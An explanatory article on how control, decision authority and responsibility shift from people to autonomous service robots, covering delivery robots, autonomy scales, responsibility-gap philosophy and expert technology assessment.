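# How control and responsibility shift from people to autonomous service robots

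## What a service robot takes over from people

A service robot is a robot that does useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial manufacturing. They carry meals along sidewalks and linen through hospitals, scrub station floors, mow lawns and help in care homes. Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before, according to *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body.

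A courier who delivers a meal also picks the route, judges the traffic, finds the right door and is accountable if somebody gets hurt. When a robot delivers the meal, its software makes some of those decisions and the companies that build and run it make others. Other parts of the job fall to people who may never have agreed to do them, such as shop staff, the customer or passers-by.

### What counts as a service robot

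The standard definition comes from ISO 8373, the robot vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021). It defines a service robot as a robot in personal or professional use "that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". It defines industrial robots separately, by their use for automation in an industrial environment. The 2021 edition also made medical robots a separate category, but *Service robots*, the definition page of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), explains that the federation still includes them in its service-robot report for practical reasons.

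ISO 8373 requires a robot to have some degree of autonomy, which is the ability to carry out intended tasks without human intervention, based on its current state and sensing. The requirement is loose for service robots. The International Federation of Robotics' statistics include machines that need no active human help, machines that a person steers the whole time, and everything in between, so one cannot tell from the term "service robot" how much a person still does.

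The harder difference from factory work is the surroundings. *Service robotics* (Decker, Dillmann and colleagues, 2011), a framework for assessing the technology from several disciplines, starts from the production hall, a confined space where engineers redesign the whole process around the robot and a safety cage normally keeps people away from it. Most services happen where people already are. A layperson has to deal with the robot, third parties wander into its path, and the owner can adapt the place only a little. A farmer can rebuild a cowshed around a milking robot and train the farmhands, but nobody can rebuild a shopping street around a robot or train everyone who walks down it.

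When Decker and colleagues wrote, defence, rescue and security made up 30 percent of the professional service robots sold, and agriculture another 25 percent. Those robots worked under expert supervision or on protected ground. Transport and logistics is now the largest category, with 117,000 units in 2025. The federation has traditionally included vehicles that move goods inside factories in this category, so the figure doesn't show how many robots work among the public. The cage in a factory determines in advance what happens when a person and a robot meet, but on a sidewalk someone or something has to decide on the spot.

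### One delivery, step by step

*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) gives the best close description of who does what in a robot delivery. Cheon and Shin spent more than 120 hours walking beside delivery robots in two Seoul districts, and interviewed field operators, staff from 15 businesses and over 30 people who regularly shared the street with the robots. Both districts are state-supported test areas, so the companies may well have posted more people beside the robots than an ordinary commercial fleet would. Starship Technologies, a large operator of delivery robots, explains its own design on its public pages. These pages show what rules the company builds in, but are much weaker evidence of how often the rules hold. The delivery described next combines both sources.

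Delivery robots in Seoul shifted the physical work of loading from motorcycle riders to shop staff. A rider walks into the shop, takes the bag and works out how to carry it, hanging a drink from the handlebar if the box is full. A robot stays outside, so staff had to acknowledge its arrival in an app separate from their till software, enter the preparation time, carry the food out and load it. They also split large orders between several robots and called in extra ones through an "SOS" function. The pressure to be punctual moved to staff too, because the platform recorded preparation times, and a worker who was slow to open the lid got repeated alerts and then a phone call. The one real decision staff kept was whether to accept robot orders, and some shops stopped accepting them when they were busy.

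The rider also chose the route, perhaps on a phone's suggestion, and could abandon it halfway. With a robot, the company makes much of that choice before the first order by deciding which paths are open, and the onboard software steers within them. Starship maps the pavements of a new area in advance and sets where its robots may and may not go, according to its *Robots ‘in the wild’* (2022). Other makers work similarly. In April 2026, Avride had at least one robot mapping a two-mile radius in Arlington, Virginia, according to Egitto's *Self-driving delivery robots begin exploring the sidewalks of Arlington* (2026).

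Couriers used to decide for themselves how fast to move on the sidewalk and how to get past other people, but designers now make these choices for delivery robots in advance. According to Starship's *Who we are*, its robots travel at about 6.4 kilometres an hour, slow down when something is beside them and stop when something is in front. The company says elsewhere that the robot reverses out of the way on a narrow sidewalk. Cheon and Shin saw something close to the opposite in Seoul, where robots typically held their course and honked or played a voice message asking to pass, and pedestrians stepped aside. The same robots went silently around dogs, signs and boxes. Cheon and Shin call this "robot privilege". The two accounts concern different machines, so they may both be right.

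A human courier decided where and when to cross a road. With a delivery robot, the company picks the crossing points when it maps the area. The onboard software decides when to cross, using sensors that detect moving objects up to 90 metres away, and the robot may stop and back up to the kerb if a car appears, according to Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022). Sometimes a person confirms the software's decision remotely. Where the crossing has a push button, Starship asks passers-by to press it, although in some areas its robots communicate directly with the traffic lights.

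The company can also stop its robots from using a crossing. In October 2026 a Starship robot in Tallinn entered a crossing on a red light and collided with a bus, and Starship then rerouted its robots away from the junction, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The change applied to every robot that used the junction, whereas a courier who made the same mistake would have changed only their own habits.

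A courier can lift a parked bicycle aside or walk around it, but a Seoul shopkeeper described a robot that "just waits until someone moves it". Drainage grates, tactile paving and sidewalk ramps also caused trouble for robots. When a Starship robot needs help, it alerts a remote operator, who monitors robots from a distance and steers or advises them. Starship's *Robots rolling around the community* (2022) reports that each operator handles tens of robots, whereas the company once needed two or three people for each robot. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, gives a figure of about twenty robots per operator. Remote advice is of limited use when a robot has fallen off a kerb, so Starship asks passers-by to lift it, though the operator may still choose its way out.

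At the handover, a courier climbs the stairs and, if the address is wrong, phones or asks a neighbour. A delivery robot stops at an agreed pickup point, and the customer goes outside, presses an unlock button that appears in the app once the robot is in range, and lifts out the food, according to Science Museum Group's *Starship Technologies Self-Driving Delivery Robot*. One Greek takeaway in Leeds said it preferred human couriers partly for this reason and partly because the robot can take only one order at a time, according to 商傳媒's *矽谷科技遊說英國政府成功 擬開放送貨機器人上人行道引爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese retelling of an investigation by the British outlet openDemocracy. In Seoul, field operators in casual clothes followed the robots, hid in nearby buildings during the handover and came out only when a customer struggled.

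If something breaks, a human courier calls the shop and sorts it out. In Seoul, a field operator handled the robot's problems with a smartphone and a controller. The operator could free or restart the robot, but engineers elsewhere had to repair lasting software faults. "Developers aren't here—just us," one operator told Cheon and Shin. The shop also bore some of the consequences. One owner, who thought the robot was better than a rider in some ways, still had to make the phone calls when it ran late.

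### Control, decision authority and responsibility

The courier had nearly all the control and responsibility for the delivery, so there was little reason to distinguish the parts. These distinctions become necessary when a robot makes the delivery.

Control is the practical power to direct, correct or stop the robot while it acts. Decision authority is the standing to choose what happens in a given situation, whoever or whatever carries the choice out. Responsibility means being the one who must see to a task or answer for its outcome, and it comes in several kinds:

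- Causal responsibility belongs to whoever or whatever contributed to an outcome, with or without fault.
- Task responsibility is the duty to see that a particular job gets done.
- Moral responsibility makes a person a fair target of praise or blame.
- Legal responsibility covers the duties and penalties that the law imposes, including liability, the duty to pay for damage.

In *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Coeckelbergh points out that most philosophical accounts of responsibility focus on the moral kind. He proposes a wider framework that also includes causal responsibility, responsibility within relationships, and "narrative" responsibility, which concerns making sense of what happened.

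A passer-by who lifts a delivery robot back onto the kerb has, for a few seconds, more control over it than anyone else, but has no authority over the delivery and no duty to help with it. If the robot then sets off and hits a cyclist, the passer-by is one of the causes of the collision. Whether it is fair to blame them depends on what a stranger could have known about how the robot would behave once its wheels touched the ground, which is usually very little.

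If the software proposes to cross and the remote operator confirms, the operator formally has authority over that choice. But the operator sees only what the cameras send, at a moment set by the software, with other robots waiting on the screen. The operator therefore has less practical power to get the choice right than the formal authority suggests. Shop staff have the task responsibility of loading on time but no authority over the size of the cargo box or how often the app sounds an alert.

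Legal responsibility can stay with one party even as control shifts. Starship states that it insures its whole operation and bears full responsibility, according to 商傳媒. If that holds in practice, the company pays for damage even when an operator or a stranger had control. This is the company's own assurance, reported second-hand, and the same report quotes the pedestrian charity Living Streets, which considers it unclear who is responsible after an accident. Payment also would not settle who deserves blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and it seems no person can fairly be held to account for it.

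### Levels of autonomy

Engineers and psychologists have mostly described the same division of work with scales of autonomy. In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) break a task into sensing the surroundings, planning what to do, and acting. For each part, they ask whether the person, the robot or both do it. They use the answers, and who steps in when there is trouble, to define ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy. The table lists six of these levels, each with a typical service robot, though a particular product may rank higher or lower.

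| Level | Sensing | Planning | Acting | A service robot at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Person and robot | Person | Person and robot | Bomb-disposal robot that an officer drives from a distance |
| Batch processing | Person and robot | Person | Robot | Floor scrubber that repeats a route a cleaner has taught it |
| Shared control with robot initiative | Person and robot | Person and robot | Robot | Sidewalk delivery robot that alerts an operator when it is stuck |
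| Executive control | Robot | Person and robot | Robot | Hospital cart that staff send to a named ward |
| Supervisory control | Person and robot | Robot | Robot | Patrol robot that a guard watches throughout and can override |
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Lawn mower that works alone inside a set boundary |

A robot's level of autonomy affects how much attention it needs from people. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, observes that a person has to attend to a teleoperated robot for the entire task, whereas a delivery robot needs supervision and orders only at intervals. One operator can therefore look after many delivery robots.

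The scale is less useful as a guide to responsibility. The lawn mower in the bottom row is fully autonomous only because its owner has already decided where the lawn ends and when to mow it. Two delivery robots could be at the same level even if one company lets its operators refuse a crossing and the other only lets them advise. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, warns that a single autonomy label can hide such differences. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable.

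*Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) cites one study that concluded people trust a more autonomous robot more, and another that concluded they trust it less. The first seems to have measured autonomy by how much people intervened, and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities. Both results could be true, because the studies used "autonomy" to mean different things.

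### Three kinds of autonomy

The sociologist Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) classifies autonomy by what the machine does on its own. He was writing about computer systems in general, for the Swiss technology-assessment study *Die Verselbständigung des Computers* ("The computer becomes autonomous"), but his distinctions carry over fairly easily to robots.

A machine with behavioural autonomy carries out a programme without help, as a delivery robot does when it follows a mapped path. A machine with decision-making autonomy also chooses among behaviours, such as passing a pedestrian, stopping or reversing. One with informational autonomy also generates some of the rules it uses to choose. Starship writes that each of its robots continues to learn about its surroundings to improve its journeys and driving. How far that amounts to informational autonomy depends on whether engineers check what the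 software has learned before the fleet uses it.

These differences affect responsibility more directly than the ten levels do. When a robot executes a programme, somebody wrote the behaviour and can be asked why. When it selects among options, somebody still wrote the options. If the robot learned the rule it follows, there may be no author to ask, only people who chose the training data, the tests and the release date. Much of the argument over responsibility gaps is about whether those choices are enough to hold someone responsible for what the robot does.

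Schulz-Schaeffer also argued that people who use autonomous machines must serve them in return. The café worker in Seoul whose app keeps beeping until she opens the lid is an example.

### When control goes back and forth

A robot's level of autonomy can change several times in a working day. Each morning, the Seoul operators drove their robots by hand to waiting positions. The robots then set out when orders came in, with the operators stepping in when needed, and at five o'clock the operators returned them for charging. A design has variable autonomy if control alternates between person and robot during use. Beer, Fisk and Rogers allow for this in their scale by temporarily placing a robot at a lower level when a supervisor overrides it and gives it a new goal.

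It matters whether the robot or a person can start the transfer. Starship's robots alert the operator, so the operator does not have to watch every machine constantly, but help arrives only for difficulties the software detects. A robot that misreads a red light, as Starship believes one did in Tallinn, may send no alert. A field operator walking behind with a controller can step in without one, but the company must then pay a person to follow each robot, and those wages are most of what it hoped to save.

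A robot moving at walking pace can usually just stop while it waits for an operator's answer. Stopping is harmless on a wide sidewalk, a nuisance to wheelchair users on a narrow one, and dangerous halfway across a road. The operator who then takes over has seconds to understand a situation that someone else's software produced, and sees the street through a camera. Someone must also decide when the robot can go on alone. Unless the system logs the time of each transfer of control, an investigator may be unable to establish who was in control when any harm occurred.

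## Philosophical arguments about responsibility for robot actions

Even a perfect log of who controlled a robot at each moment would not show who deserves blame for a harm. Philosophers have argued about who is responsible for what robots do since 2004, often with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Home care is a harder case because the robot may pass control to someone who is ill or not in the house.

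*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) describes a care robot that helps older people manage their medication. Some people need only a spoken reminder at set times. A person with dementia may need the robot to move around the house and do much more itself, and the right amount of autonomy can change as the illness does. Too much or too little could mean a missed dose or a loss of independence. Reinmund and colleagues ask who should be accountable if control shifts unexpectedly.

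Suppose such a robot manages the evening tablets of a woman with mild dementia who lives alone. A care company rents it out, and her daughter is the emergency contact. Over several months, the software has learned what confidence level it needs to act on its own. One evening, the robot cannot determine from its camera images whether the woman has already emptied the tray. It stops, unlocks the tablet drawer, asks her to take over and alerts her daughter, who is driving. The woman doesn't remember whether she took her tablets, so she takes a second dose and ends up in hospital, although no part of the robot has broken.

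### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument to which most later writers respond. In numbered form it runs:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the maker or the operator meets this condition.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what it does.
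4. Human supervision often cannot restore that control, because the machine has better information, acts too fast or would cost too much to watch.
5. Learning machines make mistakes, and some of these do harm.
6. For some harms, therefore, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias supports premise 2 by pointing to the operating manual. A maker that describes what a machine will do gives the operator control over it, and the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described. For example, someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

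The loss of control in premise 3 comes from changes in programming. A programmer who writes every line can inspect and correct each one, but Matthias describes neural networks as black boxes whose contents engineers can only infer from tests. In reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error and may continue to do so after delivery, so mistakes are part of how it works. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

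For premise 4, Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. An expert could check every result and take responsibility for it, but nobody would need the program if an expert were available. Similarly, the family rented the medication robot because nobody could come every evening.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of people and AI agents, counts Matthias among the "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap cannot be resolved. That seems a little unfair, because he denied only that traditional concepts of responsibility could close the gap, and he ended by calling for a solution in moral practice and legislation. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together, whereas the replies below are mainly about moral responsibility.

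Matthias's argument applies to at most part of the medication case. Perhaps nobody could have predicted how sure the software would need to be by that evening. But an engineer chose to have the drawer unlock when the software isn't sure enough, which leaves the decision to a woman with dementia. That was an ordinary design decision, and on Matthias's premises the maker is responsible for it. A responsibility gap could remain only for what the software learned, and only if the maker had no good way to limit or check the learning.

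The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished four gaps, which *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists as culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. After the double dose, there might be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the handover to the daughter, nobody who must answer for it in public, or nobody who had seen preventing it as their job. One gap can occur without another. For example, an engineer may be able to explain the software completely and still not deserve blame.

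*Consent Chain Degradation* adds a "consent gap", in which no identifiable consent authorises a robot's specific physical action. The woman may have agreed to a robot that brings her tablets, but not to one that unlocks the drawer and leaves the dose up to her.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue against the control requirement in premise 1. Their reply relies on the difference between predicting a particular event and knowing that events of that kind happen. Nobody could have predicted a double dose on that particular evening, but anyone who builds a medication robot knows that patients sometimes take their tablets twice.

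Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure and did not know it was coming. But she knew the risk, was able to weigh it and chose to drive, so she is a fair candidate for blame. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same about someone who uses a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon. The user cannot know when or where an accident will happen, but the kinds of accident are limited and familiar, and a user who doesn't know them should have found out.

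This is a good objection to the control condition, but it fits home care less neatly. Lauwaert and Oimann name the user as the most obvious culprit, yet their conditions require a person who can weigh risks and decide. In home care the user is the patient, and a woman with dementia may not be able to do this. Her daughter can, but she may know only what the company told her about handovers. The maker and the care company knew the most and had the best opportunity to think about double doses, so the argument applies more strongly to them than to the family.

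Whether a harm is foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. A "medication error" is foreseeable with any robot or nurse, but perhaps nobody imagined a camera failure that leaves a confused patient in charge while her daughter is driving. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap may exist where the consequences really are unforeseeable.

They also doubt that a responsibility gap would matter much. If the purpose of blame is prevention, a programmer can often correct the fault even if there is no one to punish. If the purpose is to affirm the victim's dignity, a community can do that in other ways, such as a funeral. The argument about prevention is weaker than it looks, because someone still needs a reason to correct the fault, and a company that expects no blame may put it off.

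Danaher goes further, arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes desirable because they relieve people of the burden of tragic choices. This argument might apply to a robot that has to decide which of two patients to help first, but it does not excuse the unlocked drawer, which was simply a poor choice.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

A company could declare before delivery that it will answer for whatever its robots do. Starship's assurance that it bears full responsibility for its delivery robots is roughly such a declaration, though it mainly concerns damage. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create gaps in moral responsibility, and asks whether certain people could close them by declaring that they take responsibility. If they can, premise 1 is false, because a person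 could be responsible for an outcome without having known about it or controlled it.

The best support for this idea is that people ordinarily create obligations by speaking when they make promises. A declaration made before any harm also gives the company a reason to test its handovers and lets the family know whom to call. After the double dose, the company could not excuse itself by pointing out that the woman had taken control.

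The main objection to declaring responsibility in advance, which Kiener (2024) discusses in *AI and Responsibility*, is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. This seems right about blame but wrong about most other things, since a company can take on a duty to pay, explain or make repairs. If it could take on guilt this way, it could appoint a junior employee to be guilty on its behalf, and few people would think the employee deserved the blame. An advance declaration can therefore settle task responsibility and much of the liability, but it cannot show who, if anyone, did wrong.

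### Shared responsibility

Robots work within plans and organisations that people have made. Kiener concludes that harm from AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He defends a form of responsibility called strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. They need not have been at fault or able to foresee the outcome, so Kiener rejects premise 1 for this form of responsibility.

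His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a car whose software speeds up when fog seems to clear, and whose owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because these two factors combine. In the medication case, a developer made the robot hand over when it was unsure, a tester never tried this with a confused patient, and a manager accepted a working daughter as the only backup. Kiener argues that each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. The developer, tester and manager each owe the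 family an answer. The daughter may owe one too, since she agreed to be the contact, though she is probably blameless.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It calls the responsibility gap a mirage. It argues that an AI system that works by optimisation cannot bear any responsibility, so none has passed to it, and designers, deployers and operators each remain responsible for their own part. But Matthias's argument does not depend on the machine becoming responsible. He argued that no person meets the conditions for responsibility, and showing that the machine doesn't meet them either does not refute him. The paper also makes operators responsible for mandatory checks, which in the medication case could mean that a woman with dementia has to check the robot.

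Not knowing who is responsible differs from nobody being responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A sleeping crew member had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was.

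Kiener admits that an abundance of responsible parties creates a problem, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) describes the result for the person who needs care. When responsibility is spread across a network, it becomes "nobody's specific moral concern". The daughter could end up phoning five offices and hearing from each, truthfully, that the other four are also responsible. Kiener points out that an advance declaration helps, because the company has volunteered and the family does it no injustice by approaching it first.

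Some philosophers will object that answerability is only a duty to explain and still leaves nobody to blame. Kiener asks why anyone would still need blame once a fair system for demanding explanations exists, though he leaves room for it if an explanation reveals that somebody was at fault. His answer is reasonable in the case of the double dose, because the family would first have to find out whether the tester was careless or didn't know that patients with dementia would use the robot.

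### Whether the robot can answer

The arguments so far look for a human who is responsible. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) argues that people can also demand an explanation from a care robot, though it makes no sense to blame one. He imagines a robot that reveals a resident's private stories while moderating a discussion in a care home. This harms the resident's interests just as it would if a person had told the stories, so the resident may ask the robot why it revealed them. The robot chose its action using programmed priorities and learned patterns, which it can report. Kropf concedes that current robots cannot be sincere in the full sense that a good moral explanation requires.

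*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026) takes the more common view that robots carry out functions while caregivers, designers and institutions remain responsible. This differs less from Kropf's view than it seems to, because Kropf doesn't want to blame robots either. If the medication robot accurately reports that it could not detect whether the tray was empty, the daughter learns something useful. But she still needs a person to explain why leaving the decision to her mother seemed sensible.

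### Meaningful human control

It would be better to design robots so that the gap never opens. This is the aim of meaningful human control, an idea from the political debate about autonomous weapons. It targets premise 3, because it asks makers to build autonomous machines over which people keep the right kind of control. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions:

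- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation, who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

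Both conditions build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Matthias also took his idea of control. Matthias looked for an individual who could predict and direct the machine, whereas Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven consider the whole system of people, software and procedures, which can respond to human reasons even when nobody is steering. They also insist that having a person in the process is not enough for meaningful control, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

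By the tracking condition, the medication robot reduces human control when it hands over to the woman, even though a person now makes the decision. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to rely on a confused patient's memory, but the robot responded only to the camera's uncertainty. A robot that kept the drawer locked until the daughter or a nurse replied would do better, at least for medicines where a late dose is safer than a double one. The tracing condition depends on whether somebody at the company understood that the robot could hand over to patients who were unable to judge. It fails if everyone assumed that a colleague had thought about it.

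Critics usually object that these conditions are hard to measure. Tracking concerns what a robot would do in situations that may never occur, so tests can cover only some of them, and somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. People's reasons also conflict. The woman may want to manage her own tablets, while her daughter wants certainty and the company wants fewer alerts. Tracing requires evidence of what a person understood, and a signed training form is weak evidence.

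Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to turn tracking into more specific design requirements. They use the example of cars that switch control between a driver and software, such as Teslas on Autopilot, and compare tracking with an account of control from engineering and traffic psychology. These cars are the closest match to the medication robot, though a driver has a licence and is already in the driver's seat. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, finds an ambiguity that needs resolving before designers can apply the framework. At present, the two conditions probably work better as questions for a design review than as a measurement.

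Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on variable autonomy and found few studies, if any, that connected it with responsibility. Most of the studies they reviewed took place in simulations or contrived settings, and there was almost no qualitative evidence about how people experience such robots. The reviewers' guidelines emphasise forward-looking responsibility, the obligation to bring about a good outcome, as well as the backward-looking kind, which assigns praise or blame. Before delivering the medication robot, somebody should have asked who would receive control on an ordinary evening and what state they would be in. That duty exists whether or not there is a responsibility gap afterwards.

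### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that someone will be blamed unfairly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Elish doesn't dispute Matthias's premises, and both could be right about the same accident.

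Elish's clearest example of a bad handover is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the automation passed primary control to the pilots. The two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic and all 228 people on board died. The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which means that only the human can have failed if the handover then goes wrong.

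Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose a handful of famous accidents and relied heavily on American press coverage, so her cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does.

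The difference between the two accidents also matters for the medication robot. If the robot had silently given the wrong dose, nobody at home could have known, and people would probably have blamed the maker. Because it handed control to the patient first, the log shows that she was in control and that her daughter didn't answer an alert. The handover may therefore protect the company more than it protects the patient.

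People become worse at overseeing a robot after it has worked well for months. Reinmund and colleagues cite the human-factors researcher Endsley's "automation conundrum", which holds that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. A daughter who stops checking on a robot after six months without a mistake is doing what most people would do.

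Some replies to Matthias close the responsibility gap by holding the user responsible or by giving operators a duty to check everything. These arguments can justify a moral crumple zone. A person's responsibility depends on whether they had the information, time and means to do better, and neither the woman nor her daughter had them.

### What argument alone cannot settle

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that part of this dispute repeats older disagreements about responsibility, especially about the importance of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If a robot gives a double dose and no one is to blame, someone who thinks responsibility requires a fitting target for resentment may find a gap, while someone who thinks it is enough that a person owes the family an explanation will not. More facts about the robot are unlikely to change either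 view.

Other parts depend on facts that no definition of responsibility can supply. Premise 3 holds only if the software keeps learning in people's homes, and a maker can instead freeze the software's behaviour before delivery. The foreseeability reply depends on what the company knew from its tests and from earlier incidents. Experiments are needed to find out whom people blame, while who has to pay depends on the law. Whether the daughter could have taken over in time depends on how quickly the alert reached her, what information it contained and how many false alarms she'd had that week.

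## Expert technology assessment of service robots

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's intended and unintended consequences, done to inform the people who make decisions about it. With service robots, a maker's decisions can largely determine whether, months later, a person is able to take over from the robot in time. Technology assessment examines such decisions while someone can still change them.

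DRZE's *Technology assessment*, an introduction from a German reference centre for bioethics, points out that consequences, strictly speaking, come from what people decide and do with technology, not from the technology itself. The distinction is useful with robots. When a robot is said to have made nurses busier, it is usually because a manager bought the robot and left the nurses to unload it.

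The same consequence can be welcome to one group and unwelcome to another. *Robots, artificial intelligence and humans*, a report on a public event of the German engineering academy acatech, retells an example by Michael Decker, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). A larger train station gets commuters to work faster, but its neighbors get building noise and lose green space. An assessor therefore has to ask who benefits and who is worse off, as well as how large the benefits are.

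Parliaments were the first to use technology assessment. The US Congress founded the first institution for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, according to *Assessing Technological Innovations* (Heyen et al., 2022). Congress wanted to supervise the executive better, kept receiving contradictory studies, and lacked information relevant to its decisions, according to the lecture slides *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Decker, 2022). Congress closed the office in 1995, but by then the idea had spread to Europe. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Austria and the European Parliament all have technology assessment bodies. Ministries also commission studies, and some research groups start their own.

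Decker and various co-authors, many of them at KIT, produced much of the expert work on service robots. He co-wrote the 2001, 2011 and 2017 studies described below, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

### From definition to recommendation

Experts start a study by defining its subject, which Decker and colleagues (2011) found difficult when they planned their assessment. One definition describes robots as sensorimotor machines that extend the human ability to act, but this would cover a modern car or airliner and much of the equipment in a sensor-filled home for older people. The experts will not examine whatever their definition leaves out. For instance, if they define a delivery robot as the vehicle alone, they will not study the remote operator's workload.

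Next, the experts choose contexts of use, because they can't judge a robot without knowing where it works and for whom. Decker and colleagues chose farming, road traffic and the private home, and ordered them by how much users can be expected to learn about the machine. A farm can require its staff to pass an examination before working with a robot. Drivers need a licence, insurance and regular inspections of the car, but they can't be required to become robotics experts, because almost everyone should be able to drive. At home, the user may be a child or a sick person who can't read the manual. Older users may also give unsuitable instructions or overestimate what the robot can do.

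Home users can do little of the setup, so the robot or an internet service has to do most of it. As a result, the software has the most freedom to adapt itself in the home, where users are least able to notice mistakes.

Experts from each discipline then put their own questions:

- **Technology:** Does the robot complete the service, and can it find its way in a place it doesn't know?
- **Economics:** Who has a reason to buy it, what does it cost to adapt the building, and do the people who bear the costs also get the revenue?
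- **Law:** Who pays for damage, and do the rules encourage care without stopping development?
- **Psychology:** Which tasks go to the robot and which stay with people, and may the robot act or correct someone without an instruction?
- **Philosophy and ethics:** Is the robot desirable, and what would count as a successful replacement for something a person did?

Decker and colleagues proposed using "seed texts" so that readers would not have to reconcile five separate reports. Each expert writes a text that colleagues in the same discipline would accept, the whole group discusses it, and the author revises it until it supports a joint recommendation. For example, a lawyer might write that someone must always supervise the robot. The psychologist replies that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, so the lawyer has to specify what the supervisor should do. KIT's *Interdisciplinary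 technology assessment of service robots*, the project's public description, lists politicians and the interested public as readers, along with the disciplines themselves.

The procedure requires experts to respond to each other's arguments, but it has no formula for weighing lower costs against a patient's increased loneliness. Its recommendations are only as good as the arguments for them, so the group wanted readers to be able to follow those arguments.

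### Liability, vetoes and robots as tools

The German study *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker and colleagues, 2001) marked the return of technology assessment to robots after a period when assessors had mostly studied factory jobs. It makes 16 recommendations, three of which directly concern who has control and who is responsible for the outcome.

Under the assessment's liability proposal, which deals only with compensation and not with blame, a robot's owner would pay only if the owner or the owner's helpers were at fault, for example through poor maintenance or organisation. The manufacturer would be liable for mistakes in design, production and instructions. Because an outsider who gets hurt can rarely show what went on inside the machine, the proposal would reverse the burden of proof and make the owner share responsibility for the robot's opacity. The assessment also suggested insurance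 modelled on ordinary liability cover.

Decker's conference talk *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern?* (2017) quotes in full another recommendation, on people's place in the control hierarchy. People must keep the power to set a robot's purposes. They can take responsibility for a robot only if they can understand, predict and influence it. Whenever a robot gets scope to make its own decisions, the people affected should be told and should agree, and in medical treatment and care a refusal should act as a veto.

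This veto goes further than an emergency stop because it lets a patient keep a robot out of the room, not just halt one that is already there. But the assessment accepts tacit as well as explicit consent, which weakens the right considerably. A patient who says nothing when a robot comes in counts as agreeing, even if she didn't know she could refuse.

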